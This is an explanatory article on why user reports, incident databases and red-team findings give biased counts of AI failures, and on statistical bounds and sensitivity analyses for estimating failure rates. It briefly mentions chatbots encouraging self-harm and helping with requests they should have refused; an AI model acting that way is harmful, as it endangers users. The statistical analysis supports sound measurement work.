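# What user reports and red-team findings can show about AI failure rates

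## How failures get reported, and why the sample misleads

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its uses in which it does something wrong, such as giving a false answer or helping with a request it should have refused. A popular chatbot holds far more conversations than anyone can read, so most of what people know about its failures comes from cases that somebody had a reason to record. Users press a thumbs-down button or send a complaint, journalists and volunteers log harmful events in public databases, and testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and note what worked. These collections can contain thousands of real failures, but nobody recorded how likely each one was to be included, so a count of them doesn't give the failure rate.

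### What decides whether a failure gets in

Users can report only the errors they notice, and many barely check. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about using chatbots, 11 of them experienced users from technology companies and universities. Some of the experienced users skim an answer's structure and trust a "gut check", or paste the answer in unchanged when time is short. Users who do spot an error usually don't report it, because it is easier to reword the request, open a new chat, try a different model or fix the text by hand. The inexperienced participants tended to give up, and several did not know they could give feedback. Feedback here includes telling the chatbot that it got something wrong, which is much easier than complaining to the company. Even so, Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in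 which only about 4% contain any feedback.

Formal ratings are even rarer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and an in-house coding assistant, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. They attribute this to developers having little reason to interrupt their work. They also point out that users react to how good an answer seems, so a user can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake. Users therefore complain about some good answers and don't report the best-hidden failures. Positive feedback is also scarce. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), it makes up 1.25% of user messages, since people who have what they came for often just leave.

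Publicity matters more for incident databases, which collect accounts of harmful events involving AI. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that no law compelled anyone to report such events, so the database relies on incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. It advises readers to treat the contents as representative of "public incidents" only. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles a similar monitor from outside outlets' news articles, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

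*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must exist and survive, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Biases at these stages multiply, so modest differences become large. For example, a harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter gets through about half the time, while a harm with a 50% chance at each gets through once in 64. The paper's example of a harm likely to be recorded is an American chatbot's shocking output that goes viral and forces the company to issue a statement. Its unlikely example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country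 that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern.

Severe failures are more likely to be reported, but mostly when the harm is sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) expects news-based collections to miss technical failures in which nobody dies, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects reports to rise with public interest in AI and to decline as incidents become routine. Much of this is informed judgement about how news works rather than measurement, because nobody has a list of the harms that went unreported.

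In adversarial search, a tester (a "red team" when a developer organises the work) tries to make the system fail. The findings depend on what the tester thinks of trying, how skilled they are and when they stop. A good tester may find in an afternoon a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations, yet never try a dull question that the system gets wrong every day. Failed attempts may leave no record. Mengesha and colleagues encounter this problem with criminals who attack through AI, who "declare nothing" and whose failed attacks go unreported, so an analyst can count successes but has no number of attempts to divide them by. Test findings can also be mixed with other reports. When the same researchers searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were safety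 tests.

### Selection probability, and three kinds of missing data

Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations in a month and users report 2,000 of them. Company reviewers read all 2,000, confirm 1,200 as failures, and find nothing wrong in the other 800. Assume, generously, that the reviewers never make a mistake.

The company wants the *target failure rate*, the share of all uses in a stated population in which the system fails. Here the population is the month's million conversations. Dividing 1,200 by 2,000 gives 60%, the share of failures among reports, but the company can learn almost nothing from it about the failure rate across all million conversations. Dividing 1,200 by 1,000,000 gives 0.12%, which is right only if users reported every failure. To estimate the target rate from the reports, the company needs the *selection probability*, the chance that a given use enters the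 dataset.

Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. The company knows the outcomes of 2,000 conversations but not of the other 998,000. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the missing data. The answer depends on a classification that statisticians still use.

Data are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same chance of being missing. This would be true of the company's data if it had picked its 2,000 conversations by lottery. Data are *missing at random* when that chance is equal only within groups that the analyst can see. For example, paying customers might report three times as often as free users, while within each group a bad conversation is no more likely to be reported than a good one. The analyst can correct for this because the account type is on file. In all other cases, data are *missing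 not at random*, because the chance depends on the missing value itself or on things that nobody recorded. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often under heavier objects, which may be hard to recognise from the recorded weights.

Survey statisticians have a related pair of terms. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, call selection *ignorable* when

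P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x)

where R = 1 means that the case is in the sample, x stands for its recorded features and y for its outcome. In words, once the analyst knows the recorded features, the outcome has no further bearing on who gets in. This corresponds to missing at random. The term is unfortunate, as they concede, because the analyst still has to use x to undo the selection. Selection is *non-ignorable* when it still depends on the outcome, or on unrecorded causes of it, after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. User reports are about as plain a case as one could ask for, since people complain about a conversation because it went wrong.

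### Reweighting, and what it needs

A lopsided sample would be no great obstacle if the selection probabilities were known. Number the conversations from 1 to N. Let Yᵢ be 1 if conversation i failed and 0 if it did not, let Rᵢ be 1 if someone reported it, and let πᵢ be its selection probability. Then

failure rate = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ = expected value of (1/N) Σ RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ

The second sum includes only reported conversations, because Rᵢ is 0 for the rest. Conversation i enters it with probability πᵢ and then counts 1/πᵢ times, so on average it counts once. A reported failure that had a one in four chance of being reported counts for itself and three unreported failures. This method is called *reweighting*. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights 1/πᵢ instead of N. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, start from that variant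 to study groups that have no reliable list of members, such as homeless people. They also state that the plain sample average is biased whenever 1/πᵢ is correlated with the outcome.

Reweighting requires the πᵢ. In a designed survey the statistician knows them because the statistician set them, but nobody set the probability that an irritated user would press the report button. Chen, Li and Wu stress that the analyst can't estimate it from the sample alone, because the sample holds no information about the cases outside it. Their remedy is to use a second sample, drawn with known probabilities, that records x but not y. A chatbot company can do better because it has logs of every conversation, with its length, topic and account type. From these it can work out how often long conversations or medical ones draw a report, but not how often *failed* ones do, which is the number the formula requires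 under non-ignorable selection.

The other requirement is that no πᵢ equals zero. A failure that no user could notice never enters the sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the month had 3,000 failures that users could notice, of which they reported 40%, and another 5,000 that no user could notice. Even with correct weights, the estimate would be 3,000 failures, a rate of 0.3%, when the true rate was 0.8%.

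Adjusting for recorded details such as topic may not remove the bias that arises when failure itself makes a report more likely. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) took 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and dropped the half or so that fitted none. By this measure, 62.5% of answers were good. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some answers. When the chance of a rating varied only by topic, reweighting by topic gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users could be up to three times as likely to respond as satisfied users on the same topic, the estimate was off by 12 points. The error rose to 25 points when they could be up to ten times as likely, and to 31 points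 at up to thirty times.

Reweighting by topic corrects the mix of topics but not the imbalance within each topic. Using finer topics doesn't fix this as long as bad answers within them still attract more ratings than good ones. Morandi and Viswanathan attribute the problem to having too few equations, because each topic provides two counts (ratings and positive ratings) but has three unknowns (the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users). They get within 4 to 13 points of the true share of good answers by assuming rough values for the response rates, and they argue that an operator can learn the necessary facts from the feedback channel. That seems too hopeful, because the channel provides only counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and a surplus of thumbs-down can come from users who are quick to complain or from bad answers.

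### Two worlds, one set of reports

The same shortage of equations afflicts the company with its 2,000 reports. Here are two accounts of its month.

| | Low-failure world | High-failure world |
|---|---|---|
| Target failure rate | 0.3% | 3% |
| Failures | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of failures reported | 40% | 4% |
| Reported failures | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Non-failures | 997,000 | 970,000 |
| Share of non-failures reported | 0.080% | 0.082% |
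| Reported non-failures | 800 | 800 |
| Unreported failures | 1,800 | 28,800 |

The failure rates differ tenfold and the reports are identical. The reason is that the reports depend on the failure rate only through a product: 0.003 × 0.40 and 0.03 × 0.04 both come to 0.0012. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, set out the general version for customer ratings. Applied to the company, with *a* for the chance that a failure draws a report and *b* for the chance that a non-failure does, the data impose a single condition:

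0.0012/a + 0.0008/b = 1

The first term is the failure rate and the second is the rate of non-failures. One equation with two unknowns has a curve of solutions, and the two worlds are two points on it. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only find the range of failure rates along that curve, which gives worst-case bounds.

No statistical test on the reports can distinguish the two worlds. If conversations are independent draws, each one has the same chances in either world: 0.12% of becoming a confirmed report, 0.08% of becoming an unconfirmed one and 99.8% of producing no report. Any statistic the company computes from its reports therefore has the same distribution in both. A month with ten times the traffic would give more precise estimates of those three percentages, but they would still be the same in both worlds. Reading the 1,200 confirmed failures more closely would not help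 either, because whatever their mix of topics and severities, there could be 1,800 unreported failures or 28,800.

The company cannot even rule out that its selection is ignorable. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which data are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data exactly as well. For the chatbot, the counterpart has 600,000 failures and 400,000 non-failures, and users report 0.2% of each, which again gives 1,200 reported failures and 800 reported non-failures. A 60% failure rate with random reporting is implausible, but only because of what we already know about chatbots and people. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), an analyst can sometimes refute the missing-at-random assumption,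 though never verify it, when two or more variables have missing values. The company cannot refute it this way because only the outcome is missing from its data.

Outside knowledge may also make one of the two worlds look more likely. Users seldom give feedback, so a 4% reporting rate for failures seems more plausible than 40%. But the feedback figures from ChatGPT and Google's coding assistant are shares of all conversations, so they don't show how often people report serious failures. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how many times more likely a failure is to be reported than a non-failure. Otherwise, someone has to read a random sample of the conversations that nobody complained about. Among 1,000 of these, about 2 would be failures in the low-failure world and about 29 in the high-failure world.

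## What the reports alone imply: worst-case bounds

Even if nobody reads the unreported conversations, the company can use its 2,000 reports to rule out some failure rates. The economist Charles Manski introduced the standard method in 1989. The analyst assumes nothing about the unobserved cases and finds the lowest and highest rates that fit the data, which are the *worst-case bounds*. Economists use the term *partial identification* for the general approach of deriving a range, rather than a single number, from data and stated assumptions.

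### Filling in the blanks

Reviewers reached a verdict on 2,000 of the month's million conversations, leaving 998,000 without one. If none of those 998,000 were failures, the month had 1,200 failures, a rate of 0.12%. If all of them were, it had 999,200, a rate of 99.92%. The true rate could be anywhere in between. The upper limit is below 100% only because the reviewers cleared 800 conversations.

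Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such limits from the law of total probability, which splits the failure rate into a part from the reported conversations and a part from the rest:

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0)

As before, Y = 1 means that a conversation failed and R = 1 that someone reported it. The company knows three of the four quantities on the right. Users reported 0.2% of conversations and left 99.8% unreported, and 60% of the reported ones were failures. The company doesn't know the failure rate among unreported conversations. Call it q:

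failure rate = 0.6 × 0.002 + q × 0.998 = 0.0012 + 0.998q

Since q is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives 0.12%, and setting it to 1 gives 99.92%. These limits are 99.8 percentage points apart, which is the share of conversations that nobody reported. For any yes/no outcome, the range is as wide as the unobserved share, because the formula multiplies q by that share. The company therefore can't narrow the range much by collecting more complaints, since ten times as many would still leave it 98 points wide.

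These limits have no margin of error because the company has counted every conversation in the month. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, develop a formal theory for finite populations like this one and find their bounds the same way, by replacing the missing values with the most extreme ones possible. Sampling error would matter if the company used this month's figures to predict next month's.

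The method also works for graded outcomes. Chen and colleagues show that, on a rating scale from 1 to M, the width of the range for the average rating is M − 1 times the share of ratings that are missing. If 10% of customers rate a service and give it 4.2 out of 5 on average, the average over all customers could be anywhere from 1.32 to 4.92.

Without further assumptions, user reports can still show that a system fails too often, but they are almost useless for showing that it fails rarely. If the company had promised a failure rate below 0.1%, its 1,200 confirmed failures would prove that it broke the promise. If it had promised a rate below 1%, the reports could not show whether it kept the promise.

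### Collections without a total or without non-failures

The calculation above needs the total number of conversations and the number that reviewers cleared. Many collections of failures lack one or both.

Suppose a consumer group holds the same 2,000 reports, but the company won't disclose how many conversations the chatbot had. The group knows that at least 1,200 failures occurred, but it can't calculate the failure rate. Those failures would be at least 0.12% of a million conversations or at least 0.00012% of a billion. If an outside estimate showed that the chatbot had held no more than 10 million conversations, the failure rate would be at least 0.012%. A press release about "more than a million conversations" would not set a minimum rate, since the real number could be far larger.

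An incident database has a different gap, because it records only failures. Suppose it lists 1,200 failures, and an analyst knows that they came from a million uses. The failure rate is at least 0.12%, as before, but it could be as high as 100% because the database has no record of uses that went well. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) starts with the same kind of range for a disease, because a positive test confirms an infection but a negative one may be wrong. If the analyst doesn't know the total number of uses, the database gives only a minimum count of failures.

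An upper limit of 99.92% is barely different from one of 100%. The missing non-failures matter more once an analyst adds assumptions, because some assumptions are useful only when the collection contains both failures and non-failures.

### What each assumption buys

According to Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, economists usually start with the range that the data alone give. They then add assumptions one at a time and report how each changes that range, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the data.

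One mild assumption, which statisticians call *monotone selection*, is that failures are at least as likely to be reported as non-failures. It implies that unreported conversations fail no more often than reported ones, so q is at most 0.6 and the failure rate is at most 0.0012 + 0.998 × 0.6 = 60%. This ceiling equals the share of failures among the reports, so the consumer group can use it without knowing the total. The incident database contains only failures by design, so its ceiling is an uninformative 100%.

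Monotone selection is plausible for most complaints, but not for all. Suppose the failure is that a chatbot helps with a request it should have refused. Users who get the help have no reason to complain, while users who are refused often do. Failures are then less likely to be reported than non-failures, so the share of failures among the reports is a floor on the failure rate for all such requests. If users complained about 1,000 of these requests and reviewers found that the chatbot had helped with 50 of them, it would have helped with at least 5% of all such requests. Stoye makes a similar point about disease testing, where the usual assumption could fail if people feel stigma about getting tested.

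An analyst can lower the ceiling on the failure rate much further by assuming that users report at least some minimum share of failures. The failure rate equals the rate of reported failures divided by the share that users report. If that share is at least 1%, the failure rate is at most 0.12% / 0.01 = 12%. If it is at least 4%, the ceiling is 3%, and if it is at least 40%, the ceiling is 0.3%. Any minimum above 0.2% gives a lower ceiling than monotone selection does.

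The minimum reporting rate has to apply to the average over all failures, including ones no user could notice. In the earlier example with 5,000 unnoticeable failures, users reported 40% of the noticeable failures but only 15% of the total, so a minimum of 40% would put the ceiling below the true rate. The same reasoning can raise the floor. If at least a quarter of failures are unnoticeable, users report at most three quarters of all failures, and the failure rate is at least 0.12% / 0.75 = 0.16%.

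The table shows what these assumptions give for each kind of collection, using the same 1,200 failures.

| Assumption | Reports, total known | Reports, total unknown | Failures only, total known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% to 99.92% | At least 1,200 failures, no rate | 0.12% to 100% |
| Monotone selection | 0.12% to 60% | At most 60% | 0.12% to 100% |
| Users report at least 4% of failures | 0.12% to 3% | 1,200 to 30,000 failures, no rate | 0.12% to 3% |

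An analyst can also combine groups by assuming they share a failure rate. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

This could help a chatbot company that has nearly complete records for one small group. Suppose employees held 10,000 conversations with the chatbot, rated 9,000 of them and found 180 failures. The worst-case bounds for the employees are 1.8% and 11.8%. If the public had the same failure rate, these bounds would replace the bounds of 0.12% and 99.92%. That assumption is doubtful, though, because employees may ask different questions and know the product's weaknesses.

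### When some reports are wrong

Even the floor of 0.12% depends on how many complaints the reviewers read and confirm. If nobody had read the complaints, the floor would be zero, because all 2,000 could concern good answers. If reviewers had read only 500 and confirmed 300, the floor would be 0.03%. The company also has to count conversations rather than complaints, because otherwise a user who complains twice about one answer would add two failures.

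Reviewers can make mistakes too. Stoye gives a standard correction from medical testing, which applies equally well to them:

true share of failures = (confirmed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that reviewers confirm, and *specificity* is the share of good conversations that they correctly judge to be good. Suppose sensitivity is 100% but specificity is 70%, so reviewers wrongly mark 30% of good conversations as failures. The true share of failures among the reports is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (1 + 0.7 − 1), or about 43%. That is 857 conversations instead of 1,200, which lowers the floor to 0.086%. If reviewers wrongly marked 60% of good conversations as failures, all 1,200 confirmed failures could be false alarms, and the floor would be zero.

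Missed failures have the opposite effect. If the reviewers never marked a good conversation as a failure but missed a fifth of the real failures, the reports would contain 1,500 failures. The floor would rise to 0.15%, and the ceiling under monotone selection from 60% to 75%. The company needs to know how accurate its reviewers are to trust either limit, and it could check by having experts rejudge some of the conversations.

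### Bounds on COVID-19 infections

Health authorities had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They knew how many people had tested positive, but they had tested few people, mostly those with symptoms or close contact with a known case. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses data from Illinois, New York and Italy to bound the share of the population that had caught the virus. By April 6, 2020, the authorities had tested between 0.5% and 1.7% of people in these places, so the worst-case range was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three.

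Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which is monotone selection again. They also assumed that every positive test result was correct, but that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had the virus.

In New York, 40.8% of tests were positive. For the upper limit, Manski and Molinari counted the positives and 40% of the negatives as infected, which gave 40.8% + 0.4 × 59.2% = 64.5%, and applied that rate to the whole population. For the lower limit, they assumed that no untested person had the virus and counted only the positives and 10% of the negatives, which together made up 0.8% of the population.

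| April 6, 2020 | Population tested | Tests positive | Manski and Molinari's range | Stoye's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 27.9% |
| New York | 1.7% | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 58.3% |
| Italy | 1.2% | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 26.3% |

Stoye noticed that Manski and Molinari's upper limits could never fall below 40%, whatever the data. Even if every test had come back negative, their assumption would have allowed 40% of the people tested to be infected, and therefore 40% of everyone else. Stoye instead assumed that tests detect between 70% and 95% of infections, which the medical literature supported at the time. Italy's upper limit then becomes 18.4% / 0.7 = 26.3%, about half of Manski and Molinari's figure. Both analyses use the same assumption about who gets tested, so the difference comes entirely from how they treat false negatives. An analyst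 of user reports could make the same mistake by assuming that up to 40% of cleared conversations were failures, since no set of reports could then bring the upper limit below 40%.

More testing did little to narrow the ranges. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) gives updated ranges for April 24 of 0.4% to 52.5% for Illinois, 1.7% to 61.8% for New York and 0.6% to 47.1% for Italy. The Illinois range had widened slightly.

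The bounds still told people something about how deadly the virus was. By April 6, 12.5% of Italy's confirmed cases had died. Manski and Molinari calculated that the death rate among everyone infected was between 0.1% and 8.6%, so the figure for confirmed cases was too high for infected people as a whole. But they assumed that at least 10% of negative results were wrong, and Stoye notes that they could not have ruled out 12.5% if they had allowed for every negative result being right.

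Later surveys looked for antibodies, which show past infection. *Cumulative incidence and diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 infection in New York* (Rosenberg, Tesoriero and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of 15,101 grocery shoppers and estimates that 14.0% of the state's adults had caught the virus by March 29. In Italy, a survey of 64,660 people between late May and mid-July put the share infected nationally at 2.5%, according to the Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, the results of the seroprevalence survey illustrated*. Neither survey is a perfect check, because the New York shoppers were not a random sample and the Italian survey fell short of its target of 150,000 people. Still, both results fall inside the ranges and far below the upper limits. Manski and Molinari's upper limit for Italy in early April was about twenty times the survey's figure.

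Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated that doctors had diagnosed only 8.9% of New York's infections. They needed a survey to find this figure, which is equivalent to a reporting probability. *What Can We Learn about COVID-19 Infection Rates and Infection Fatality Rates* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how Hortaçsu, Liu and Schwieg tried to do without one. They used travel patterns and random testing in Iceland to estimate that tests had confirmed 4% of US infections by March 13. They had to assume that infected travellers spread the virus at the same rate in Iceland as in the American counties they studied, and they warned that their results were very sensitive to such assumptions.

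### The objection that the bounds are too wide

Survey statisticians considered worst-case bounds long before Manski did. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used the idea for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Manski adds that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a related calculation in 1954, and that by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting figures were too large to be useful. The problem is even more serious for chatbots, because a survey might lack answers from a fifth of its sample, while the company lacks 99.8% of its outcomes. A manager can learn almost nothing about how well the product works from knowing that its failure rate is between 0.12% and 99.92%.

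Manski replies that the width of the bounds shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions. If an analyst uses the same 2,000 reports to announce a failure rate of 0.3%, almost all of that precision comes from what the analyst assumed about the other 998,000 conversations. Manski calls such unsupported precision "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which estimated how far people could trust their antibody test results by assuming that 5% of the population had caught COVID-19, though it admitted it did not know the true figure.

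He also proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wide range. Manski and Molinari followed this principle. They acknowledged that readers might want narrower ranges than theirs, but said they saw no credible basis for the assumptions that would produce them.

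The reply is convincing about what the data can show, but it doesn't justify stopping at the worst case. Nobody believes that 99.92% of a popular chatbot's conversations fail, and it is better to state that knowledge as an assumption others can dispute than to ignore it. One such assumption is a limit on how much more likely failures are to be reported than non-failures.

Wide ranges can also be enough for a decision. Manski recommends choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*. Suppose the company could buy a safeguard for $20,000 a month that prevents every failure, and each failure does $10 of harm. At the floor of 0.12%, failures do $12,000 of harm a month, so buying the safeguard is $8,000 worse than not buying it. At the monotone-selection ceiling of 60%, they do $6 million of harm, so *not* buying it is $5.98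 million worse than buying it. The rule favours buying because its worst possible shortfall is smaller.

This rule's weakness is that the choice depends heavily on the ceiling, so a company that knows very little will nearly always end up paying for precautions. Here the company would go without the safeguard only if it could defend a ceiling below 0.28%. With 1,200 confirmed failures, it would have to show that users report at least 43% of all failures.

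## Sensitivity analysis: bounds when selection is limited

The worst-case range for the chatbot company is so wide because it allows any connection between a failure and a report. In a *sensitivity analysis*, an analyst limits that connection, calculates which failure rates remain possible, and repeats the calculation with looser or tighter limits. For user reports, the natural quantity to limit is the *selection ratio*, which is how many times more likely users are to report a failure than a non-failure.

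### The selection-ratio formula

Let p be the target failure rate, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that users report a failure and a non-failure, as before. Reported failures then make up p × a of all conversations, and reported non-failures make up (1 − p) × b. Dividing the first by the second gives

pa / (1 − p)b = (a/b) × p/(1 − p)

The left side is the odds of failure among the reports, meaning the number of failures per non-failure. It equals the selection ratio, a/b, times the odds of failure among all conversations, p/(1 − p).

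The company's reports contain 1,200 failures and 800 non-failures, so their odds are 1.5. If k stands for the selection ratio, the population odds are 1.5/k, and

failure rate = 1.5 / (k + 1.5)

A ratio of 1 gives a failure rate of 60%, a ratio of 50 gives 2.9% and a ratio of 500 gives 0.30%. The last two ratios are close to those in the high-failure and low-failure worlds, which are 48.5 and 498.5. At ratios this large, doubling the ratio roughly halves the failure rate, so if an analyst knows the ratio only to within a factor of ten, the failure rate is equally uncertain.

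*AccretionLink* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves the same formula for a different problem, in which an adversary chooses which of a person's genuine posts a profiling program sees. It also shows that an upper limit on the ratio gives a lower limit on the population rate, and that a lower limit on the ratio gives an upper limit on the rate. Without any limit on the ratio, every population rate between 0 and 100% is possible, because for each rate there is a ratio that would produce the observed odds.

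The formula doesn't use the total number of conversations, so the consumer group can apply it to the 2,000 reports without knowing the total. The group couldn't calculate a failure rate by assuming that users report at least 4% of failures, but if it assumes a ratio between 50 and 500, it gets the same range as the company, 0.30% to 2.9%. The formula doesn't help with an incident database, which contains only failures, because the odds of failure are infinite and stay infinite when divided by 50 or 500.

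A known total caps the ratio. Users can't report more failures than there were, so *a* is at most 100%. If *a* is 100%, the 1,200 reported failures were the only ones that month, users reported 800 of the other 998,800 conversations, and the ratio was 1 / 0.0801%, or just under 1,250. The formula then gives 0.12%, the same as the worst-case floor.

The total also leaves little uncertainty about *b*. For failure rates from 0.12% to 10%, users reported between 0.080% and 0.089% of non-failures. Nearly all the company's uncertainty is therefore about *a*, and a ratio of 50 means that users report about 4% of failures.

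Analysts who think only of the failures that users complain about can easily guess too high a ratio. In the earlier month with 5,000 unnoticeable failures, users were about 500 times more likely to report a noticeable failure than a good conversation, but only 186 times more likely to report a failure of any kind.

### Selection probabilities that vary from case to case

Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means*, assume that the selection probabilities are unknown but all lie between two stated limits. They weight each case by 1 divided by its selection probability, so the weights have limits too. Their interval runs from the smallest to the largest weighted average that weights within those limits can produce. They applied the method to needles that a syringe tracking and testing programme had collected in New Haven, Connecticut.

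The analyst can find the largest possible average without trying every combination of weights. Giving a case more weight pulls the average towards it, so the analyst gives the largest allowed weight to every case above the average and the smallest to every case below it. This moves the average, which may put some cases on the other side of it, so the analyst repeats the step until the weights stop changing. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Selection Bias in Observational Studies* (Tudball, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) sets out this procedure and shows that the best weights always switch from one extreme to the other at a single cut-off.

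Suppose reviewers give five reported conversations harm scores of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and each conversation had between a 10% and a 50% chance of being reported. Each score's weight is the inverse of that chance, so it can be anything from 2 to 10. The plain average is 3.6. Giving the scores above it, 5 and 10, a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 2 raises the average to 6.0. The score of 5 is now below the average, so its weight drops to 2. This raises the average to 6.4, which is the maximum because no other score has crossed the average. Repeating the steps with the weights swapped gives a minimum of 1.7.

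A yes/no outcome has only two kinds of case, so each end of the interval gives one kind the largest weight and the other the smallest. Suppose the company assumes that every conversation had between a 0.08% and a 40% chance of a report. The weights then run from 2.5 to 1,250. At the lower end, each failure counts 2.5 times and each non-failure 1,250 times, so the odds are 3,000 to 1,000,000 and the failure rate is 0.30%. The upper end swaps the weights and gives 99.87%. The odds formula gives the same answers with selection ratios of 500 and 1/500, since 500 is 40% divided by 0.08%.

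The upper end is useless because the limits on the probabilities also allow users to report *good* conversations 500 times as readily as bad ones. The company needs a separate assumption to rule that out. If it assumes that users report bad conversations at least as readily as good ones, the upper end falls to 60%, and if it assumes at least 50 times as readily, the upper end falls to 2.9%. Aronow and Lee's assumption also requires every conversation to have a positive minimum probability of being reported, which excludes failures that no user could notice. The odds formula allows for such failures because it needs only the average reporting rate over all failures.

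### Narrowing the interval with other knowledge

Tudball and colleagues argue that Aronow and Lee's intervals are often implausibly wide, partly because they don't incorporate what is already known about the population. Miratrix and colleagues use one kind of prior knowledge, the shape of the outcome's distribution. They narrow the interval for the average by discarding weights that would imply an implausible shape for the population, such as a lopsided one when the analyst is confident that it is symmetric.

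Assumptions about the shape of a distribution rarely help narrow the bounds when the outcome is yes/no. A chart of failures and non-failures has two bars, and the failure rate determines the height of both. Assuming symmetry would mean assuming a failure rate of 50%. Miratrix and colleagues also use a looser condition called log-concavity, which broadly means a single peak with no heavy tails, but any two-bar chart satisfies it. Shape assumptions would be more useful if an analyst scored failures from 0 to 10 for severity.

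Known population totals can narrow the bounds much more. Tudball, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias*, tested such totals on UK Biobank, a health study that enrolled only 5.5% of the people it invited. They estimated how much staying in school until 16 raises a person's chance of earning more than £31,000 a year. The unadjusted estimate was 0.18, or 18 percentage points. They then assumed that a one-standard-deviation increase in each of several characteristics, such as income and education, could at most double or halve a person's odds of joining. Under that assumption, the estimate could be anywhere from −1.34 to 0.94, a range too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative.

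Under the weights that produced those extremes, about 96% of British households would have earned more than £31,000, when the real figure was 21%. Tudball and colleagues therefore kept only weights that matched four known facts: the study's response rate, the share of men in the population, the share of households above £31,000 and the average age. The interval shrank to between 0.08 and 0.22. The income and age facts seemed to narrow it most.

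A chatbot company should not expect so much, because the income fact was nearly the population average of the outcome, and the company's equivalent would be the failure rate it is trying to find. The company does know its total, so its weights must add up to 1,000,000. The weights behind the 99.87% figure add up to about 1.5 million, which is impossible, but excluding them only lowers the upper bound to 99.8%.

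Its logs are more useful. Suppose they show that 20% of conversations were long, and that the reports break down like this:

| | All conversations | Reported failures | Reported non-failures | Failure rate at ratios of 50 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 200,000 | 900 | 300 | 5.7% to 0.60% |
| Short | 800,000 | 300 | 500 | 1.2% to 0.12% |
| Combined by share of conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 2.1% to 0.22% |

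Long conversations fail more often and also draw more reports, so they make up 60% of the reports but only 20% of the traffic. Using the logs to correct for this lowers the range from 0.30–2.9% to 0.22–2.1%. The upper bound is still about ten times the lower because, as with reweighting by topic, the imbalance within each group remains. The correction also changes the assumption from a ratio of 50 overall to a ratio of 50 within each group, so an analyst has to say which one is meant.

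### Rosenbaum's bounds and the marginal sensitivity model

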